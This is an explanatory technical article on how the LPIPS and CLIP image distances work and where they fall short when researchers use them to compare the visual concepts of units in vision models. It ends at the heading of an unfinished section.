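# LPIPS, CLIP and SSCD distances for comparing visual concepts

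## What does it mean to compare two parts of a vision model through images?

LPIPS, CLIP distance and SSCD each measure how alike two images are by passing both through a trained neural network and comparing the numbers it produces. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) was designed to approximate human judgements of small visual differences, CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining) to match images with captions, and SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection) to find edited copies of a picture.

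Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, also use such measures. They want to know what a given part of a vision model responds to, and whether two parts respond to the same thing. This is not obvious from the model's weights, so they collect images that activate each part, measure how alike those images are, and use the results to draw conclusions about the parts.

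### Units and activations

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input. Each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's list. An activation that is high for some images and near zero for others is a clue to how the two groups differ.

A *unit* is a single neuron, a channel, a direction in the model's activations, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained on those activations). A *component* is any separable part of the model, such as a unit, a whole layer, or an attention head (a sub-block that passes information between regions of the image).

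Neurons and channels differ in convolutional networks, where a layer applies the same small detector at every position in the image. *Feature Visualization* (2017) writes an activation as layer[x, y, z], where x and y give the position and z gives the detector. A neuron is one entry, and a channel is all the entries that share a z. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) averages a channel over all positions to get one number per image.

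A layer of N neurons gives each image x a vector f(x) of N activations. A direction u is a list of N weights, and its activation on x is the weighted sum f(x) · u. A single neuron is the direction with one weight equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so the same procedures work for neurons and directions. Single neurons still seem somewhat special. According to *Feature Visualization*, random directions often look interpretable, but less often than single neurons do.

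### Images as evidence about a unit

A concept is the visual property that researchers think a unit responds to, such as a colour, a texture or a kind of object. Researchers infer the concept from images they find or make, because the model contains no label for it.

Researchers find images that strongly activate a unit by running a large dataset through the model, sorting the images by the unit's activation and keeping the top few, called its top-activating images. They can also make such images using feature visualisation. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains this as the reverse of training, because the weights stay fixed while the image changes. The procedure starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency noise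 that activates the unit strongly but resembles nothing. Practitioners therefore penalise noise, or jitter and rotate the image between steps so that only robust patterns survive.

Photographs and synthetic images each give only a partial account of what a unit responds to. It is often unclear which part of a photograph caused the activation. If the photograph shows a koala in a tree, the cause could be the fur, the black nose, the bark or the leaves. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) adds that the common practice of looking at the nine images that activate a unit most strongly may reveal only one of several types of feature it responds to. A synthetic image is better evidence of cause, because everything in it is there to raise the activation, but it usually shows a single extreme case.

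A single synthetic image can be misleading about what a unit detects. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers used optimisation to generate several different images for the unit, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, and fur texture turned out to be the better description. The photographs that activated the unit included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

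Klindt and colleagues preferred photographs for measurement. In earlier experiments, people had tried to predict a unit's behaviour from example images, and synthetic images had consistently helped them less than photographs did.

### Polysemantic units and sparse autoencoders

Many units appear to respond to more than one thing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) called a neuron polysemantic if it responds to multiple unrelated inputs; a monosemantic unit responds to one concept. Their example was unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They rejected the idea that it detects some subtle feature shared by cats and cars, because feature visualisation had produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork. Polysemantic neurons also complicate experiments, because intervening on one affects all its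 concepts at once (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, 2026).

A leading explanation, which *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) repeats, is superposition, in which models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. If that is right, researchers should look for directions that each carry one concept instead of studying single neurons. They usually search for these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used one to extract interpretable features from a small language model, and others have since trained SAEs on vision models.

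In the simplest version that *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes, the SAE takes an activation vector v and computes a code, usually a longer one:

φ(v) = σ(W_encᵀ(v − b))

Here W_enc is a learned matrix, b a learned offset, and σ sets negative values to zero. A second matrix rebuilds the activations from the code:

v̂ = W_decᵀφ(v) + b

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) minimises ‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖φ(v)‖₁. The squared error penalises poor reconstruction, and the λ term penalises total activity in the code φ(v), so that only a few entries are active for any one image. Each entry is an SAE feature and has top-activating images, like a neuron. In CLIP's image network, the original neurons shown in the paper respond to a mix of objects, including cellphones and rulers, while an SAE feature from the same layer may respond to parrots. *The Missing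 Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes SAEs splitting some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into more monosemantic parts.

SAE features often remain partly polysemantic, according to *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026). More troublingly, SAEs and several other interpretability methods can produce plausible-looking explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues conclude in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that findings need to be tested against explicit alternatives. A coherent set of top-activating images is therefore weak evidence until it is compared with the images an untrained model produces.

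SAEs also increase the number of units to inspect. In the CLIP experiments, the SAE codes were up to 64 times as long as the activation vectors they came from. That leaves too many sets of images to look through by hand, which is a major reason to want an automatic measure of similarity.

The interpretation of unit 4e:55 is now disputed. In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew the reading given in *Zoom In* in a new essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata attributes the apparent muddle in InceptionV1 to flaws in its architecture and to weak visualisation tools. In a version retrained with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons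 were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, while Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch.

Some support comes from language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, they measured what neurons add to the model's output, and a neuron that rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once can still fire on many unrelated inputs. Top-activating images show only which inputs make a neuron fire.

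If the V-shape account is right, 4e:55 has one concept under a measure that groups images by outline, but at least two under a measure that groups them by kind of object. Both measures would be working as intended. The number of concepts in a unit and any comparison between units therefore depend partly on what counts as the same.

### Three senses in which images are the same

One unit in the CLIP experiments activates most strongly on close-up pictures of a koala. We can compare a photograph of this kind, showing grey fur against green leaves, with two other images. One is a copy of the photograph, mirrored, cropped and tinted brown. The other shows a different koala asleep against a bright sky.

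Two images can match because they have similar colours, textures and outlines, because they show the same kind of thing, or because they come from the same picture, as an original and its edited copy do.

Two images can easily be similar in one of these senses but not in another. With enough tinting and cropping, the edited copy stops looking much like the original, though it still derives from it. If the crop shows only leaves, the two images no longer even show the same kind of thing. The picture of the other koala shows the same kind of thing as the original but doesn't derive from it. The two look quite different here, but separate photographs can also look nearly identical, as when a photographer takes two shots a second apart, without either being a copy of the other.

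Units also group images in these ways. The fur unit that responded to a spoon grouped images by looks, as did a unit in the appendix to *Feature Visualization* that responded to turtle shells and fretted instruments. A "grocery store" unit in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) grouped them by kind, since it fired for both rows of produce and a storefront, which hardly resemble each other. Klindt and colleagues compared images by average colour, LPIPS and class label. Colour and LPIPS concern looks and the label concerns kind, but none of them tests for a common source, which can also matter. If a dataset holds five copies of one koala photograph, all five may rank among a unit's top images, and their similarity would reveal very little about whether the unit responds to koalas, to fur or to that particular branch.

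### From pixels to embeddings

Subtracting one image from another pixel by pixel fails to measure similarity in any of the three senses. For example, a row of four pixels in a fine texture might have brightness 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the texture by one pixel gives 1, 0, 1, 0. The squared difference between the two rows is 1 at every position, or 4 in total. A flat grey row of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 has a squared difference from the original of only 0.25 at each position, or 1 in total. Pixel comparison therefore puts blank grey closer to the original than the shifted copy, although the copy looks the same, shows the same thing and comes from the same picture. Mirroring the koala causes similar mismatches across the whole photograph.

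Learned measures compare what a network computes from the images instead. The network that does this is the encoder. Many encoders assign a whole image a single vector, its embedding, and the usual way to compare two embeddings a and b is by the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the vectors do not affect the result.

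Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an encoder gives the original koala the embedding (3, 4), the edited copy (4, 3) and the other koala (5, 0). Each vector has length 5. The similarity between the original and the copy is (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96, and between the original and the other koala it is (3×5 + 4×0)/25 = 0.6.

Similarity rises as images become more alike, and distance falls. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so the copy is 0.04 from the original and the other koala is 0.4 from it. Cosine distance is not a distance in the strict sense, because a route through a third point can be shorter than the direct one. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1 apart, but each is only about 0.29 from (1, 1). LPIPS computes a distance directly by comparing features position by position, without an embedding of the whole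 image.

Whether 0.4 is a lot depends on the encoder and on its baseline, the value that encoder gives for unrelated images. Given the same photographs, another encoder might leave the original and the copy where they are but put the other koala at (4, −3), for a similarity of 0 and a distance of 1, because it gives less weight to the fact that both animals are koalas.

One unit might have koalas of every pose and colouring as its top-activating images, while another has grey fur on koalas and cats, and a woollen blanket that looks like fur. A distance based on texture may place the two units close together, while one based on kinds of object will tend to separate them. A copy detector will find little in common unless some of the same photographs appear in both sets. LPIPS, CLIP distance and SSCD track these three kinds of similarity to different degrees, so a finding that two units are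 alike because their images are alike leaves open which kind of similarity was measured.

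## How does LPIPS compute a distance, and which differences does it count?

LPIPS uses an image classifier to compare images. Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). They fitted it to human judgements of small, distorted patches, which limits what its values mean for whole photographs.

### From activations to a distance

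The classifier is AlexNet, VGG or SqueezeNet, all convolutional networks trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. LPIPS discards their class predictions and uses activations from several earlier layers. In AlexNet, it uses all five convolutional layers, with 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 channels. In VGG, it also uses five layers, and in SqueezeNet, it uses the first convolution and several later blocks.

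Each layer's output is a grid of positions, and each position holds a list of numbers, one per channel. To compare images x and x₀, LPIPS does the following:

1. At every position, divide the list by its length, so that it becomes a vector of length 1.
2. Subtract the vector for x₀ from the vector for x at the same position.
3. Multiply each channel's difference by a learned weight, square the results and add them up.
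4. Average over all positions in the layer.
5. Add up the averages from all the layers.

As a formula, this is

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖ w_l ⊙ (ŷ^l_{hw} − ŷ^l_{0,hw}) ‖²

Here l is the layer, H_l and W_l are the height and width of its grid, ŷ^l_{hw} and ŷ^l_{0,hw} are the normalised vectors of the two images at position (h, w), and w_l is the list of channel weights. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

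Suppose a layer has two channels, and at one position the activations are (3, 4) for x and (4, 3) for x₀. After normalisation they are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The squared differences are both 0.04, so with weights of 1 the position contributes 0.08, which is twice the cosine distance between the two vectors. The same relation holds for any pair of vectors, so with weights of 1 LPIPS measures twice the cosine distance at each position. Normalisation also removes overall strength, so a position with activations (30, 40) counts as identical to one with (3, 4).

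The released code applies the weights differently from the published formula. The formula multiplies each difference by its weight before squaring, while the code squares first, as shown in torch-fidelity's *Source code for torch_fidelity.sample_similarity_lpips*, an adaptation of the original program. With weights of 0.5, the position above contributes 0.04 in the code but 0.02 in the formula. Both versions can express the same distances, because the weights are never negative and can be replaced by their square roots. But using the released weights unchanged in the published formula gives the wrong distances.

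LPIPS distances also depend on the network, because the AlexNet and VGG versions add up different features with different weights. Each version therefore needs its own baseline. The package page, PyPI's *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, recommends using AlexNet to measure distances and VGG to optimise images, and reporting which version of LPIPS was used.

### Fitting the weights to human judgements

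The weights come from the BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity) dataset, which contains about 484,000 human judgements. Zhang and colleagues cut patches of 64 by 64 pixels from photographs and distorted them. Some distortions were ordinary edits, such as blur, noise, colour shifts, slight warps and JPEG compression, alone or in pairs. Others came from 96 small neural networks that reconstructed the patches imperfectly. Only the test set includes the output of real algorithms that enlarge images, colour greyscale pictures, deblur video or insert new video frames.

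The main test was a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC). A person saw an original patch and two distorted versions, and picked the version closer to the original, taking about three seconds on average. People can choose what to attend to when making this judgment, so the study also included a just-noticeable-difference (JND) test, which has a correct answer. A person saw the original and then a distorted version, for one second each and a quarter of a second apart, and said whether they were the same. Metrics that did well on one test tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.928).

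Zhang and colleagues used small patches so that people would judge low-level appearance, with as little influence as possible from what the picture showed. They did not ask, for example, whether two different koalas are more alike than a koala and a cat.

To fit the weights, the researchers froze the classifier and computed the distance from each original to its two distorted versions. A small second network used the two distances to predict which version people would choose, and training adjusted the weights to improve that prediction. The researchers reset any negative weight to zero, because a larger difference in a feature should not reduce the distance between two images. The AlexNet version of LPIPS has 1,152 weights, and about half ended up at zero, including about 80% in the first layer and 28% in the last. Most of AlexNet's first-layer features therefore don't affect the LPIPS distance.

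A metric earns credit for each choice equal to the share of people who made the same one. If four people out of five prefer a version, picking it earns 80%. Random guessing earns 50% on average. The 2018 results included these:

| Method | All six test sets | Real algorithms only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73.9 | 69.5 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet, learned weights) | 69.8 | 65.3 |
| AlexNet features, equal weights | 68.9 | 65.0 |
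| Network with random weights | 64.3 | 61.1 |
| Pixel-by-pixel difference | 63.2 | 60.3 |
| SSIM | 63.1 | 59.8 |

SSIM (Structural Similarity Index) is a formula from 2004 that compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. A metric can exceed the human score. Where four people in five agree, a randomly chosen person scores 68% on average, because one in five sides with the minority, while a metric that always picks the majority answer scores 80%.

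Most of the improvement over SSIM came from the trained classifier. The learned weights added only 0.9 points overall and 0.3 on real algorithms. Retraining all of AlexNet on the judgements helped with the kinds of distortion in the training data, but lowered the score on real algorithms to 64.3, below the score of the untuned features.

### Why layout matters

LPIPS is sensitive to layout because it compares only matching positions. For example, suppose a layer has two positions and two channels, and all weights are 1. Image x has the features (1, 0) at the first position and (0, 1) at the second, and image y has the same features swapped. The difference at the first position is (1, −1), and its squares sum to 2. The second position also gives 2, so the average is 2, which is the LPIPS distance.

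Averaging the features over positions before comparing them gives (0.5, 0.5) for both images, so the distance is 0. The LPIPS distance of 2 is the largest that one layer can produce with these weights, because activations in the VGG layers it uses cannot be negative. Two images with the same contents in different places can therefore be as far apart under LPIPS as two images with nothing in common.

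Real networks reduce this effect because each activation depends on a window of the image, called its receptive field. Going by AlexNet's filter sizes, the window is 11 pixels wide in the first layer and 163 in the fifth, which is wider than a BAPPS patch. If an image moves by a few pixels, most of each deep window still covers the same content.

*Foundation Models Boost Low-Level Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2024) tested this on PIPAL, another dataset of distorted images with human quality scores, by shifting each distorted image 1% to the right and leaving the original unchanged. For MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that works at several scales, the rank correlation with human scores fell from 0.562 to about zero. For LPIPS it fell only from 0.588 to 0.567 with AlexNet, and to 0.527 with VGG. The correlation barely changed for ST-LPIPS, a variant designed to tolerate small shifts.

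A koala on the left of one photograph and on the right of another is a much larger shift. In a big photograph, the two animals fall under mostly different windows, so LPIPS compares fur with leaves on both sides. The distance can be large even if a unit responds equally to both photographs, as many units would, at least roughly. When Klindt and colleagues averaged a channel's activations over all positions, they removed most of the information about where in the image the channel had fired.

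High LPIPS distances among a unit's top-activating images are therefore weak evidence that it responds to several concepts. Low distances mean that the images look alike in roughly the same places. This similarity may come from the concept or from a shared composition, such as a bright object in the centre of a dark background.

Textures have the same problem even though they fill the frame, because two crops of the same gravel, for example, rarely have their stones in the same places. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested whether metrics give two crops of one texture a smaller distance than a crop and a synthetic imitation. DreamSim, a later metric also trained on human judgements, did so more consistently than LPIPS.

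BAPPS provides little evidence for comparing images position by position. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, pointed out that the method assumes the pixels of the two images correspond. They tried averaging each layer's features over positions first, which makes the swapped images identical. With a small network, ResNet-6, this raised the BAPPS score from 69.1 to 69.7. Their best version reached 70.2 without training on BAPPS, matching the best result from 2018. Because both distorted versions come from the same original patch, the dataset contains few large changes of layout and cannot show how people would judge them.

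### Do better networks make better metrics?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that features good at recognising objects are also good at modelling human similarity judgements. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 722 ImageNet classifiers and found that it holds only up to a modest level of accuracy, beyond which better classifiers made worse similarity metrics. For example, ResNet-18 classified 52.0% of test images correctly and scored 68.5 on BAPPS, while EfficientNet-B5 classified 66.3% correctly and scored 67.2. ResNet-50 reached its best BAPPS score, 69.7, in the first few epochs of training, and its score then fell as its accuracy rose.

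The cause is still unclear. Kumar and colleagues found no correlation between a network's sensitivity to distortions and its BAPPS score. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that good classifiers learn to ignore distortions such as blur or noise because these do not change what an object is.

This is a stronger argument against replacing AlexNet with a modern classifier than against LPIPS as released. Every trained network in the comparison still beat SSIM, and learning the channel weights narrowed the gap between ResNet-6 and the much deeper ResNet-200 from 1.5 points to 0.8. Newer networks are not always worse, either. In the PIPAL experiments, features from DINO, which learns from images without labels, reached a rank correlation of 0.637 with human scores, against 0.588 for LPIPS, although nobody had tuned them on human judgements. Its successor, DINOv2, scored lower than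 both, at 0.573. Each network seems to need its own test, since neither its age nor its accuracy reliably predicts how well it will match human judgements.

In the same experiments, features from the middle of a network did better at this task than its final embedding. For one CLIP model, the correlation was 0.623 for the middle features and 0.531 for the final embedding. This suggests that the embedding used for CLIP distance has lost some of the visual detail that people notice when they compare distorted images.

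*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) proposes a more radical alternative that uses no trained network, called LASI (Linear Autoregressive Similarity Index). LASI predicts each pixel as a weighted sum of 12 nearby pixels that come earlier in the image. It fits new weights at every pixel, using only the part of the image that precedes it. These weights describe the local pattern, and the distance between two images is the average distance between their weights at corresponding pixels.

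On the BAPPS choice test, LASI scored 73.8 for ordinary edits, compared with at most 73.3 for AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet features without learned weights and 79.3 for the best trained version of LPIPS. For distortions made by neural networks, LASI scored 81.4 and the best LPIPS version 83.7. LPIPS had the advantage of training on the same kinds of distortion.

For interpretability, it matters more that LASI scores close to LPIPS than which of them scores higher, because LASI has no information about koalas, fur or any other category. A good BAPPS score is therefore no evidence that a metric captures what an image shows. Severo and colleagues question whether BAPPS is a valid benchmark beyond small patches. They also searched for pairs of images that a metric places equally far from an original although one is visibly closer, and found such pairs for both LASI and LPIPS.

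### Small changes that mislead LPIPS

LPIPS uses a neural network, so it is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image computed to alter a network's output. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) demonstrates two kinds of attack. The first altered an image towards an unrelated one while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no larger than slight noise would produce. The results looked wildly different from the original. The second made changes that people could hardly see. With VGG, these changes produced an average LPIPS distance about three times the mean distance between different images in the dataset.

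Their remedy, E-LPIPS, applies random shifts, flips, colour changes and size reductions to both images and averages the LPIPS distance over many such versions. It also uses more layers and makes a few changes inside the network. Against E-LPIPS, the second attack reached only 0.63 times the mean distance between images. The BAPPS score was 69.16, compared with 68.65 for their VGG version of LPIPS, so the extra robustness did not reduce accuracy. E-LPIPS takes longer to compute, since precise distances need 300 or more evaluations. It also doesn't make the distance less sensitive to differences in layout, because both images undergo the same shift or flip each time.

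Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (*R-LPIPS*, 2023) doubted that averaging is enough, because similar methods had failed to protect classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues had already explained why LPIPS might differ from classifiers in this respect, because an attack on a classifier only has to change its final output, while an attack on LPIPS has to change features throughout the network. They had also tested E-LPIPS against attacks designed with full knowledge of the averaging.

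R-LPIPS instead relearns the channel weights on perturbed patches. Each training step searches for the small perturbation that most damages the metric's prediction, then adjusts the weights to it. The resulting metric resists attacks better than LPIPS but is still far from immune. In one test, an attack lowered the score on neural-network distortions from 83.5 to 70.0 for LPIPS and from 83.0 to 75.2 for R-LPIPS.

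Ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain such perturbations, so these results don't undermine LPIPS distances between a unit's top-activating photographs. Distances between feature visualisations may be less reliable, because any high-frequency noise left in the images might affect the network inside LPIPS more than it affects a human viewer.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use BAPPS to test agreement with people on low-level similarity, as *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) does. Several recent projects have changed how LPIPS treats positions. For example, *Learned Lightweight Smartphone ISP with Unpaired Data* (2025) uses LPIPS+, which replaces the plain average over positions with a weighted average that emphasises important regions of a reference image. This suits a camera, where there is a correct picture to aim for. Neither of two top-activating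 images is a natural reference, so the result could depend on which one is used as the reference.

*Beyond Spatio-Temporal Priors* (2026), which matches points between images, first warps one image to line up with the other and then averages LPIPS over only the regions visible in both. This deals with the layout problem, but it needs a reliable match between the two images. For semantic identity, the project uses DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 rather than LPIPS.

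Other work has found differences that LPIPS handles poorly. *CHROMA* (2026) added two kinds of faint noise to photographs, one that preserved the usual relationship between colour channels and one that broke it. LPIPS could give both versions almost the same distance, depending on the colour space used for the noise. *PR-IQA* (2026), which builds three-dimensional scenes from generated views, reports that LPIPS often fails to distinguish fine geometric detail from artefacts. Guiding training with DINOv2 similarity gave better reconstructions.

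*CLPIPS* (Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) adapts LPIPS to a particular task by relearning only its final weights from human rankings, keeping AlexNet fixed. Twenty people used a text-to-image model to recreate target images, revising their prompts ten times for each target, and then ranked the ten results by similarity to the target. The metric's rank correlation with people's rankings rose from 0.432 to 0.524, and the intraclass correlation, a stricter measure of agreement, rose from 0.60 to 0.68.

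CLPIPS uses one set of weights for all participants, although the paper's title calls it personalised. Trinh and colleagues say they have not yet directly tested whether the new weights transfer to unseen images. Still, the gain suggests that the standard weights reflect both human vision in general and the specific BAPPS task. People trying to recreate a picture may care less about fine texture than people comparing two damaged patches.

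The 2018 paper anticipated this difficulty with the question of whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle. LPIPS uses the same set of weights whichever kind of similarity is meant. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) instead uses a perceptual metric that accepts a text prompt.

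## How does a CLIP distance work, and what does it ignore?

LPIPS compares two images position by position, so moving a koala across the frame can make the distance large. A CLIP distance compares one embedding per image and depends much less on layout. Its weaknesses come from training the encoder to match images with captions, which does little to preserve details that captions leave out.

### Training on captions

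In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, paired with their accompanying text. They first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow because many different texts can accompany the same picture. Training it to pick the right caption from a set was about four times as efficient as training it to predict even an unordered list of the caption's words.

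CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which both produce embeddings of the same length. Training takes a batch of N pairs, scales all the embeddings to length 1 and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. It then raises the similarity of the N true pairs relative to the N² − N false ones. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write the loss for the images as

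L = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(x_i · y_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(x_i · y_j / τ) ]

Here x_i is the embedding of image i, y_i is the embedding of its caption, and the sum over j runs through all captions in the batch. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for the image. A second loss uses the probability of the right image for each caption, and CLIP is trained to minimise the average of the two. The temperature τ is learned and ended at 0.01, which magnifies small differences in similarity.

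Suppose a batch has two captions, and a koala photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.25 to the other. Dividing by the temperature, 0.01, gives 30 and 25, so the right caption gets a probability of e³⁰/(e³⁰ + e²⁵), or about 0.993. Similarities of 0.80 and 0.75 would give the same probability, so the loss depends only on the differences between similarities.

### Two kinds of CLIP score

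The CLIP distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings from CLIP's image encoder. The text encoder is not used. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann et al., 2025) uses the square root of this distance, which, unlike the distance itself, satisfies the triangle inequality (the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C). Both versions rank pairs in the same order, but a similarity of 0.6 gives a distance of 0.4 without the square root and 0.63 with it.

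The term "CLIP score" can mean two things. CLIPScore, an established metric for captions, compares an image with a text. The "pairwise mean CLIP score" in *Semantic Approach to Quantifying the Consistency of Diffusion Model Image Generation* (Bent, 2024) is the average similarity between images, multiplied by 100. Images that SDXL generated from the same prompt scored 88.9 on average, and those from PixArt-α scored 93.4.

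CLIP's image-to-image and image-to-text scores are on different scales. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) found high similarities among images and among prompts, but much lower similarities between images and prompts, even though CLIP could still match them well. Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, which is known as the modality gap. For embeddings of length 1, Liang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 between the centres of the two regions.

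### What the loss rewards

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when

x · y / τ = log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ] + constant

where p(y | x) is the probability that caption y accompanies image x, and p(y) is how common the caption is overall. Take two photographs of a koala, one facing left and one facing right, and suppose that people would caption both in the same ways. Then p(y | x) is the same for both, and so is their ideal similarity to every caption. If the captions are varied enough, only one embedding fits all those similarities, so the two photographs share it and the distance between them is zero.

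Real captions sometimes mention direction or number, but learning a detail that matters for few captions does little to reduce the training loss. Radford and colleagues collected their data with 500,000 search queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each. A batch of 32,768 pairs therefore held, on average, fewer than two from any one query. Other queries may have brought in more koalas, but the caption of a koala photograph still competed mostly with captions about something else, so recognising the animal was usually enough to find the match. The training also cropped images at random while leaving the captions unchanged, which encouraged the encoder to ignore exact position.

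CLIP also represents the whole image with a single embedding. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) shows that as the number of objects in an image grows, the image's embedding moves further from each object's label. Beyond six to eight objects, it is about as far from those labels as an embedding of random noise. A unit might respond to a cup in the corner of a crowded kitchen, while the CLIP distance mostly reflects the kitchen.

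Captions can also make an encoder too sensitive to written text. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) traces this sensitivity in CLIP to captions that repeat the text visible in the image, which make reading that text an easy way to find the right caption. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP classifies images significantly worse when they contain misleading text, although larger versions do better. A watermark or shop sign shared by a unit's top-activating images could therefore reduce the CLIP distances between them, even if the unit responds to something else.

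### Different images with nearly the same embedding

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looks for visibly different images that CLIP places close together. The researchers searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of pictures from the web, for pairs with a similarity above 0.95 under CLIP but below 0.6 under DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions. They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and people answered 95.7% correctly.

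GPT-4 sorted the differences into nine patterns, which became the basis of a second test, MMVP-VLM. The test has 15 pairs of images per pattern, and each image has a short description. A model gets a pair right only if it matches both images to their descriptions. The table shows how many of the 15 pairs per pattern three models got right: the original CLIP, the best model in the 2024 comparison (DFN, trained on more carefully filtered data), and SigLIP2, a 2025 successor that *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) tested.

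| Pattern | CLIP ViT-L/14 | DFN ViT-H/14 | SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Presence of a feature | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| State and condition | 3 | 11 | 9 |
| Quantity and count | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Position and relations | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Colour and appearance | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Structure | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Viewpoint | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| All 135 pairs | 26 (19.3%) | 53 (39.3%) | 48 (35.6%) |

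Guessing independently for each image would give 25%, so the original CLIP does worse than chance. We would expect this if the two images have nearly the same embedding, because both then tend to match the same description, which is wrong for one of them. The results for each pattern also fit the argument from captions. People often name colours, and all three models do best or nearly best on them, while orientation, count and position remain hard. Larger networks and more data clearly helped with only two patterns, colour and state.

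These scores are noisy, and *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting single categories because one pair moves a category's score by 6.67 points. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) trained CLIP to agree better with DINOv2 and reports gains of 2.97, 2.96 and 2.22 points for three models, or only four, four and three more correct pairs.

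Other repairs worked better. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* raised a CLIP model from 18.5% to 30.4% by training on edited images and long captions. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) reports improvements for six CLIP-type models after training with feedback from an image generator. In *Adaptive Global and Fine-Grained Perceptual Fusion for MLLM Embeddings*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026) instead used embeddings from a multimodal language model, with extra vectors for fine detail. Their model beat other multimodal embedding models on MMVP-VLM. Distances computed with the original CLIP don't benefit from any of these repairs.

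As *un2CLIP* (2025) notes, the researchers selected test pairs that the original CLIP places close together, so the scores don't measure how common such pairs are. This selection may also explain why CLIP scores lowest on text despite being so sensitive to written words, because it would have excluded any pair whose text changed the CLIP embedding a lot. Such pairs can also be found without using DINOv2 as the reference. For *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024), researchers looked for obvious differences by eye among pairs with CLIP similarities between 0.96 and 0.99, and found enough to build another benchmark.

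A small distance also doesn't prove that the encoder has discarded the difference. Vectors with a similarity of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) argues that a language model can extract information from CLIP's image features even when comparing embeddings doesn't reveal it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that CLIP tends to ignore which property belongs to which object when it compares images with text, but not within images or text alone. MMVP-VLM scores may therefore overstate what the image embeddings lack. But a difference that barely changes the embedding also barely changes the CLIP distance, even if another network could recover it.

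### Why unrelated images score above zero

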